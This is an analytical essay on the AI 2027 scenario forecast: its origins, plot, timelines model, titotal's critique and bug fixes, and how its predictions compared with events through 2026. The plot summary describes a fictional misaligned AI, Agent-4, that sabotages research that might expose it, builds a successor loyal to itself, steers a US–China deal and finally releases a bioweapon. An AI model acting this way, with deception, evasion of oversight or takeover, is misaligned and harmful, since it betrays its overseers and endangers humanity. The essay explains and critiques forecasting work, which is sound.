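# The AI 2027 scenario, its forecasting models and its influence

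## From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, a concrete story of how events could unfold in which each period follows from the one before. It runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and describes the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on April 3, 2025, together with five research supplements. The lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the story their best guess at what superhuman AI might look like and said they aimed for predictive accuracy.

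AI 2027 asks readers to take a lot seriously. Its authors justify this partly by pointing to Kokotajlo's similar earlier attempt, "What 2026 Looks Like", which went well.

### The 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. He wrote it for an online workshop on "vignettes", short histories of the future.

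Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, as realistic as he could make it, then treated it as if it had happened and wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on for each later year. He complained that in most stories the writer starts from the ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas reality only runs forward. He also thought that people argued about the future in terms so abstract that they talked past each other, and that a story with dates would give them something definite to disagree with.

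Working forward year by year raises questions nobody has thought to ask. By the time Kokotajlo's story reached 2026, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, so he had to work out how the chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. But errors also accumulate. If each of five years has a 70% chance of being roughly right given the year before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his account. One early reader worried that writing in yearly steps may itself affect how fast events happen in the story. The same person writing in two-year steps might produce much the same story spread over twice the time.

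Some of his predictions were very close. He wrote that training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and that revenue would be high enough to pay for them within a year or so. He put the largest training run of 2024 at 5×10^25 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations), which was exactly the research group Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024. For 2025, he predicted that bigger models would be out of fashion and that the excitement would be about letting models run for longer before they answered, which is a decent description of the reasoning models that companies began to release in late 2024.

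Other predictions were wrong. The essay discusses AI propaganda and censorship at length and predicts that they will have split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which did not happen. Kokotajlo expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected AI agents to develop out of game-playing, with a breakthrough in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero arrived in 2022, and useful agents came from training on mathematics, coding and web research.

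### How good was it?

Early in 2025 a LessWrong contributor took 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the essay and graded them. The scale came from an earlier report by Arb, a research firm, on the track records of well-known futurists. Each prediction got 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss and 2 for right, plus a difficulty score from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

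| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The post's own totals are 19, 8 and 6, which don't match its yearly figures.) The share fully correct drops from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each step depends on the one before.

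These numbers are less reliable than they look. The grader spent about an hour on them, scored mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Some of the 35 predictions are also hard to grade objectively, such as the one that in 2022 "the hype is building". This subjectivity could lower Kokotajlo's score as well as raise it. The grader marked him wrong for writing that the hype would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought that prediction was completely right.

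Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk (Collier, 2026). He claimed credit for predicting the sequence from text predictors to chatbots, then to chain of thought (models that write notes to themselves as they work) and then to agents, and said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He conceded that he was wrong about the chip factories and the games. He said he had basically missed on propaganda, but added that nobody outside the bot farms really knows how large the effect is. He also thought he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, since many more people use chatbots than he had imagined.

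Collier asked Kokotajlo how much one good essay should sway anyone, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". That seems right to me, but there are reasons to give the essay little weight when judging the most dramatic parts of AI 2027.

One reason is selection, since people in 2025 were reading this essay from 2021 because it had turned out well. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a vignette of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate, but by his own account hardly anyone was writing them, so the challenge was unlikely to be met. There is also no baseline for comparison. The LessWrong commenter Thane (2025) observed that AI 2027 read like the default view in well-informed circles, and asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the earlier essay just as unsurprising. If so, the essay's record is still evidence of good forecasting, but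 more of the circle's shared outlook than of Kokotajlo's individual skill.

The accuracy of "What 2026 Looks Like" may only partly carry over to AI 2027. The grader's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones, and the second half of AI 2027 depends on what presidents, spies and committees do. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 forecasts fewer years ahead but passes through more technological transitions, which probably makes it harder to get right. "What 2026 Looks Like" is good evidence that he could see where language models were heading three or four years out. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, because nothing in the graded years resembles one.

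### A team and a second attempt

Kokotajlo had planned to continue the 2021 story past 2026, and AIs took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. Then OpenAI hired him in 2022, which limited what he could say in public, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. He resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

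Drafting had already begun by then. Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he wrote most of the first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Lifland, a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, came to specialise in forecasting timelines and takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of 2024 and did a lot of the later drafting. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. Alexander, whom AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits with "the fun parts", rewrote several drafts to make them readable.

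The team used the same method as in 2021, with more people and more rounds. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they then scrapped it and started again, many times. More than 100 people gave feedback. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which eight to fourteen people play through the development of advanced AI. The games start in the scenario's April 2027 because the AI Futures Project considers this the last moment in the scenario "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

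Lifland told Filan that a story which follows the most likely path at every step will leave out events that are unlikely in any given month but likely to happen eventually. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story never includes it, although the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. The team therefore aimed for a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. On the big questions, such as whether the AIs turn against people, they wrote what they thought most likely. The details were less certain, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs have in the story.

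### What happens in the story

The main company is OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Through 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents go from unreliable to useful, and the company uses them in its own research. AI 2027 measures the effect with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5.

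In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them can run it. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but the multiplier only reaches 4, because research also needs good judgment and computing power for experiments.

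By September the next model, Agent-4, is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The human staff can barely follow. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended, and it sabotages research that might expose this. The safety team finds signs of the misalignment, and in October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. A joint committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

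In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to depend on the successor for advice. The United States and China make a peace deal that their misaligned AIs have arranged to serve the AIs' own interests. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, once the AIs no longer need people, they release a bioweapon.

The slowdown ending starts from the same leaked memo. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning humans can read, and this time the alignment work succeeds. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, so a handful of executives and officials have power over everyone else. They use it fairly well, according to the AI Futures Project summary, and the American AI makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, giving it resources in deep space.

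Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a second to show a more hopeful path. Lifland told Filan that they also worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried for some time to write a version in which alignment takes longer than a two- or three-month pause and humanity still survives, but they couldn't find geopolitics for it that seemed realistic. So the hopeful ending depends on a lot of luck, and they do not recommend it as a plan.

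### Why 2027?

The authors' mode for superintelligence, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027. That doesn't mean they expected it in 2027 in the sense most readers would understand. A forecaster's median is the date by which they give a 50% chance, and it can fall well after the mode. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027 itself, 14% to 2028 and 11% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because a stall in progress could delay a milestone for a long time, but the milestone can't arrive before today.

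The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of the authors' median forecasts for AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, so the scenario's timeline matched his forecast when the team began writing. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland's was 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 by publication. Early versions of the same modelling work influenced both changes, which brought the two forecasts closer together.

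By then, moving the story a year later would have required a lot of rewriting, and Kokotajlo thought it would change none of the implications. The authors disclosed the gap in a footnote, and Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Some readers have still found the choice disingenuous. A story has to be set in some year, and choosing the most likely one is defensible, but the year is also the title, and many people who see the title won't see the footnote. In November 2025 the authors added a plain statement about mode and median to the foreword, where it would have been useful from the start.

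Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo first arrived at 2027 because he thought AI was already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress through a task with many steps. Kokotajlo thought companies had barely begun to train for that, and that a few more rounds of scaling might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark whose trend would leave it unsolved after 2027. The team later turned to time horizons, a measure from METR, an independent research group that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time.

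Many people thought the story was derived from the supplements, which is partly true of some of them. The team did the computing forecast early and used its numbers directly in the scenario, and they based Agent-4's goals on a list of hypotheses about what AIs might want. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones. The timelines forecast came late, when moving the whole plot would have taken a lot of work. Lifland described it and the takeoff forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible, so the model did serve as a check, but the team already had a draft set in 2027 when they applied it. Showing that the model is wrong therefore does not refute the hunch about agency training that first put the story in that year, and the model gives that hunch less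 independent support than its place beside the story suggests.

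## How the timelines model worked, and titotal's critique of it

The timelines model is a simulation of about 300 lines of code that estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this milestone as the point when the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents have to carry out experiments, but they don't have to choose which ones are worth doing.

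The inputs to such a forecast are uncertain, so each forecaster gives a range of values for each input. The simulation draws a value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of dates. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student who worked part-time at METR, each supplied their own ranges. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied a third set for one of the model's two methods.

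In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the write-up. After reading the code as well as the text, they called the model "pretty bad". Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and answered in a long comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The team published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

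### Method 1: extending the trend

Method 1 extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts in spring 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon then doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between the trend since 2019 (about 7 months) and the faster trend since 2024 (about 3.5 months).

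Lifland's central estimate of the task length an AI would need to handle was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough for real work, but he set the figure higher because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times set the scale were not top experts and didn't know the code. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half. The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

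titotal objected that the 15-minute start had no uncertainty attached, and that the model treated a recent spurt as the new long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues replied that uncertainty about the start would hardly change the result. They edited the write-up to make the assumption about the trend explicit.

The shape of the curve matters far more. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. (The remaining 10% went to growth that slows down.) If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

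T + T(1−a) + T(1−a)² + … + T(1−a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − (1−a)ⁿ)/a months.

Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 20,000 hours, because the model counts a work-year as 2,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or about 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each and 37 months with a = 0.1.

As n grows, (1−a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T/a, which is 45 months. The formula therefore makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal thought this was a serious defect. A Reddit user had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. In the formula, shortening the starting horizon by this factor of 60 billion delays the 10-year horizon by about eight months.

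Lifland and colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the date. This shifts the whole curve to the right. If the horizon today were about one minute, four doublings lower, the first doubling would take 6.9 months and the AI would need about two years to reach 15 minutes. From there the curve would continue as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the model breaks at very low starting points but noted that nobody was using it there.

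That is a good answer to the nanoseconds. It doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter, though, and a lot depends on that number:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the April model) | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The 10% was fixed in the April model, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for choosing it. Lifland added a range around it in May, which moved the median by only a month, but a different central value would have had a much larger effect.

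### Why would growth speed up?

The original case for superexponential growth was weak. One argument was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but this rested on few data points. Another was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A footnote added that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this was probably evidence against superexponential growth, because if the older models had waited longer for release, real progress was slower than the release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in the data was weak evidence and that their thinking had been underdeveloped.

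In December Lifland relied on two conceptual arguments. The first is that time horizons should eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than people at every coding task, however long, has no limit on its horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI can be built with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. METR made the same argument in its paper on time horizons.

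titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, because a person given unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. Some of this disagreement is about what a horizon measures. If it measures how hard a task is in itself, there will always be something too hard. But METR measures how long people take, and on that scale the AI only has to match people, with as much time as they had. Lifland still thinks it possible that success would drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon finite but huge.

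The other argument is that the skills needed for long tasks generalise. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, which help with every long project. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that an AI that can keep a project on track for a year has already solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard.

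titotal doubted this because AIs learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. They also worked out that the curve takes about five weeks to go from 1,000 work-years to 10,000, before counting any help from AI researchers. Computing power, data and staff barely change in five weeks, so what would cause the jump?

Both of Lifland's arguments are reasons to expect growth to speed up at some point, but they are much weaker reasons to expect it from a 15-minute horizon onward, where the April model started. Lifland's intuition is that the speed-up becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. He tested this by estimating how hard various steps would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He found each doubling about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years.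 So by his own estimate, the April curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. The largest technical disagreement still open is over how likely superexponential growth was: Lifland still concluded that it had deserved a probability above 45%, while titotal had seen no justification for even Jurkovic's 40%.

### The multiplier bug

The months counted so far assume progress at the 2024 pace. The model then uses the AI R&D progress multiplier to account for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's central estimates of the multiplier were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrives. It applies only to algorithms, which the model treats as half of all progress. The other half is computing power, which AI research doesn't speed up, so a multiplier of 3 makes overall progress twice as fast. The simulation runs one day at a time, with progress slightly faster each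 day, until the total reaches the required number of months at the 2024 pace.

This applies to every curve, including the one labelled exponential, so that curve isn't exponential in calendar time. The authors agreed that the label was confusing and added a qualifier.

titotal then ran the calculation backward, which the authors hadn't done. A backcast like this should roughly reproduce the past. Instead, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated in the same write-up that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The multiplier also fell below 1 in earlier years, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

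The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the multiplier minus one, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the extra speed should be the geometric mean, √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of the whole multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Going backward in time, the intended multiplier approaches 1 as the extra speed shrinks, but the coded multiplier approaches zero. A commenter on the critique had suggested nearly the intended formula as a fix, keeping human-driven progress constant and letting only the AI-driven part grow.

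In June, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they hadn't had the chance to examine this part of the critique closely, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. By December they had found the bug, and fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. No other direct fix from titotal's critique made a comparable difference.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's earlier data much better, while the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. Lifland and colleagues said the good fit was largely luck, because they had never tested it before publication, and that they would have caught the bug if they had.

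### Method 2: benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on Method 2, which estimates what an AI would still lack after mastering RE-Bench, a hard test of AI research made up of research engineering tasks from METR. The model uses five of these tasks. It defines saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what the authors thought the best human could get with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

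After saturation, the AI's time horizon has to grow until it can do coding projects that take people about a month. It then has to cross six further gaps, one after another. These are the central estimates, in months at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
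| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch's forecasters endorsed this method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but got a median of 2032 with their own numbers. Lifland's median was December 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027.

Most of these numbers are educated guesses. For the feedback gap, Lifland estimated how much AIs lose when they can't check several attempts against a score, then multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real tasks are even vaguer. He took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier gaps would already have covered much of the distance. He asked the chatbot o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought that seemed roughly right. titotal complained that the gaps describe a technology nobody has built, so there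 is no good way to check them. Mowshowitz largely agreed and would have used them only to inform a more general guess.

titotal had more to say about RE-Bench. The authors had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2.0, and found that AIs would saturate the test in 2026. titotal pointed out that data from the early part of an S-curve can't show where the top is. When they let the data choose the ceiling, the curve had almost reached it already. The authors answered, reasonably, that reference solutions score 1.0 and some people do better, so a ceiling near current AI scores was known to be wrong.

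The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the fitted curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first wrote that the write-up had left this input out, and called that a falsehood. The input was in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal corrected the post and apologised, but maintained that readers would still think the curve supplied the dates.

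Lifland and colleagues defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and added a sentence disclosing this. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench stage had no point. This stage was the half of Method 2 that looked most like data analysis, but it had little influence on the forecast. It was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time horizon paper, and they had run short of time.

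### A graph from outside the model

The AI 2027 website showed METR's measurements with a curve rising through them to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph when new AI models came out, and Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest was on "the faster curve we predicted". titotal noticed that the caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the timelines model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model. He had drawn a simplified version to illustrate the story and had planned to replace it with a real run, but hadn't done so.

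Months later the team found that even the simplified curve was wrong. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, when it should have made each doubling of the horizon itself 15% easier. The published curve was at the edge of the range and too high in 2025, compared with simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The AI 2027 team apologised, but said titotal overestimated the mistake's importance. A typical run from the model would have been lower in 2025, so the new results would have beaten it and looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. They are right about the direction of the error. But readers were being invited to judge the forecast by how well the points fitted a curve that came from a different calculation.

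titotal also showed how little a good fit proves. They drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
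| The 2024–25 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | never | never |

titotal didn't endorse any of these, and some of them fit only if one finds a reason to ignore the older data points. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. Mowshowitz thought everyone already knew it. Perhaps forecasters did, but it is a useful warning for anyone else who sees one curve on a chart.

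### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project had offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, who had suggested or inspired a set of changes that Lifland made in May 2025. The most important of Johnson's was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to Method 1's median. titotal had written most of the critique before these changes appeared on the website in June, and Lifland apologised for not announcing them.

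The corrections, the bug fix and a few small improvements by the team moved Lifland's median in Method 1 from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In a June comment, Lifland and Kokotajlo had written that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

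The remaining dispute is partly about how to build a model. METR's trend had only 11 data points when titotal was writing, and a model with about a dozen adjustable numbers can produce almost any date from them. titotal would rather leave out factors that nobody can measure. Lifland and colleagues think that forecasters who leave a factor out will end up adjusting for it by gut feeling anyway, so it is more transparent to put a number on it. This is a reasonable defence of including guesses, but only if readers can tell which numbers are guesses, which was hard in April 2025. Lifland and colleagues have since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". At the end of December 2025, they also replaced the model with one that has no RE-Bench stage and starts its simulation in 2012, so readers can see how well it fits the past.

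## How AI 2027 has compared with events

AI 2027 gives dates and numbers of its own, so anyone can compare it with events without running a simulation.

### Grading the first year

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, measures how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. It takes a value that the scenario gives for some date, finds when the world reached it, and expresses the pace as a multiple of the scenario's. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they take twice as long. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the scenario valuations reach $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that value in October. The growth took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

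AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress overall ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue did best relative to the scenario, with OpenAI earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. The biggest surprise was SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The scenario has the top score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

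The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. They now thought AI was helping research about as much at the end of 2025 as they had once thought it was at the start of that year. The speed-up had rarely been measured directly, so they were largely comparing one guess with another.

The score for METR's 80% time horizon depends heavily on which prediction it is measured against. Using a typical run of the April 2025 timelines model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, which is the better test of the model, the score is 1.04, slightly ahead of schedule. The score is 0.66 using the erroneous curve on the AI 2027 website, which is the better test of what the authors had shown the public.

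The total also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The authors preferred to combine the predictions by category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they think the main uncertainty is what AIs can do with a given amount of computing power.

Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 were accurate. AI assistants that could use a computer appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents did much better. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

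The authors graded themselves and chose what to count and how to weigh it, though they published their spreadsheet and in February picked the less flattering average. Outside gradings are scarcer and less systematic. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2025, put events about one month behind the scenario, because essentially everything due in August had happened by the end of September. The gap between this result and 65% is smaller than it sounds, because the scenario was only about five months old in August. A month's delay at that point is a pace of about 83%, near the top of the authors' own range. By the post's own account, these were also the easiest predictions to verify.

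In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Some of the change may come from what they counted, since they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. (They also dropped the late-2025 figures for computing power, where it had done well.)

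The authors thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. There, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and OpenBrain has security good enough to keep out organised cybercriminals. The authors saw no sign of the merger and doubted that real companies were that secure, although Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. The worst miss was public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong one.

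Revenue has since risen above the level in the scenario, according to its authors. In AI 2027, the leading company earns at a rate of $55 billion a year in 2026.

### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The authors moved their own forecasts later during 2025. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a replacement for the timelines model. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in the years before that point.

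It also has different milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes next, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

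In 2026 the forecasts shortened again. These are the two main forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

(From August the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier ones were unclear about this, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.)

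The April change came mostly from time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that METR's revised tests showed faster growth and that new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

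By August the team had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters still disagreed about superexponential growth, as Lifland and titotal had. The team therefore added two other methods. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U now and has to reach V, and the extra speed doubles every D months, the wait is

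D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, with the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model lets growth speed up as AI automates more of the work.

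The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is his figure for the current uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029 for the Automated Coder, and an uplift of 4 gives about September 2027.

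The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what a company's annual revenue would be when it first has an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. I give this agreement less weight than he does because he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

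### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

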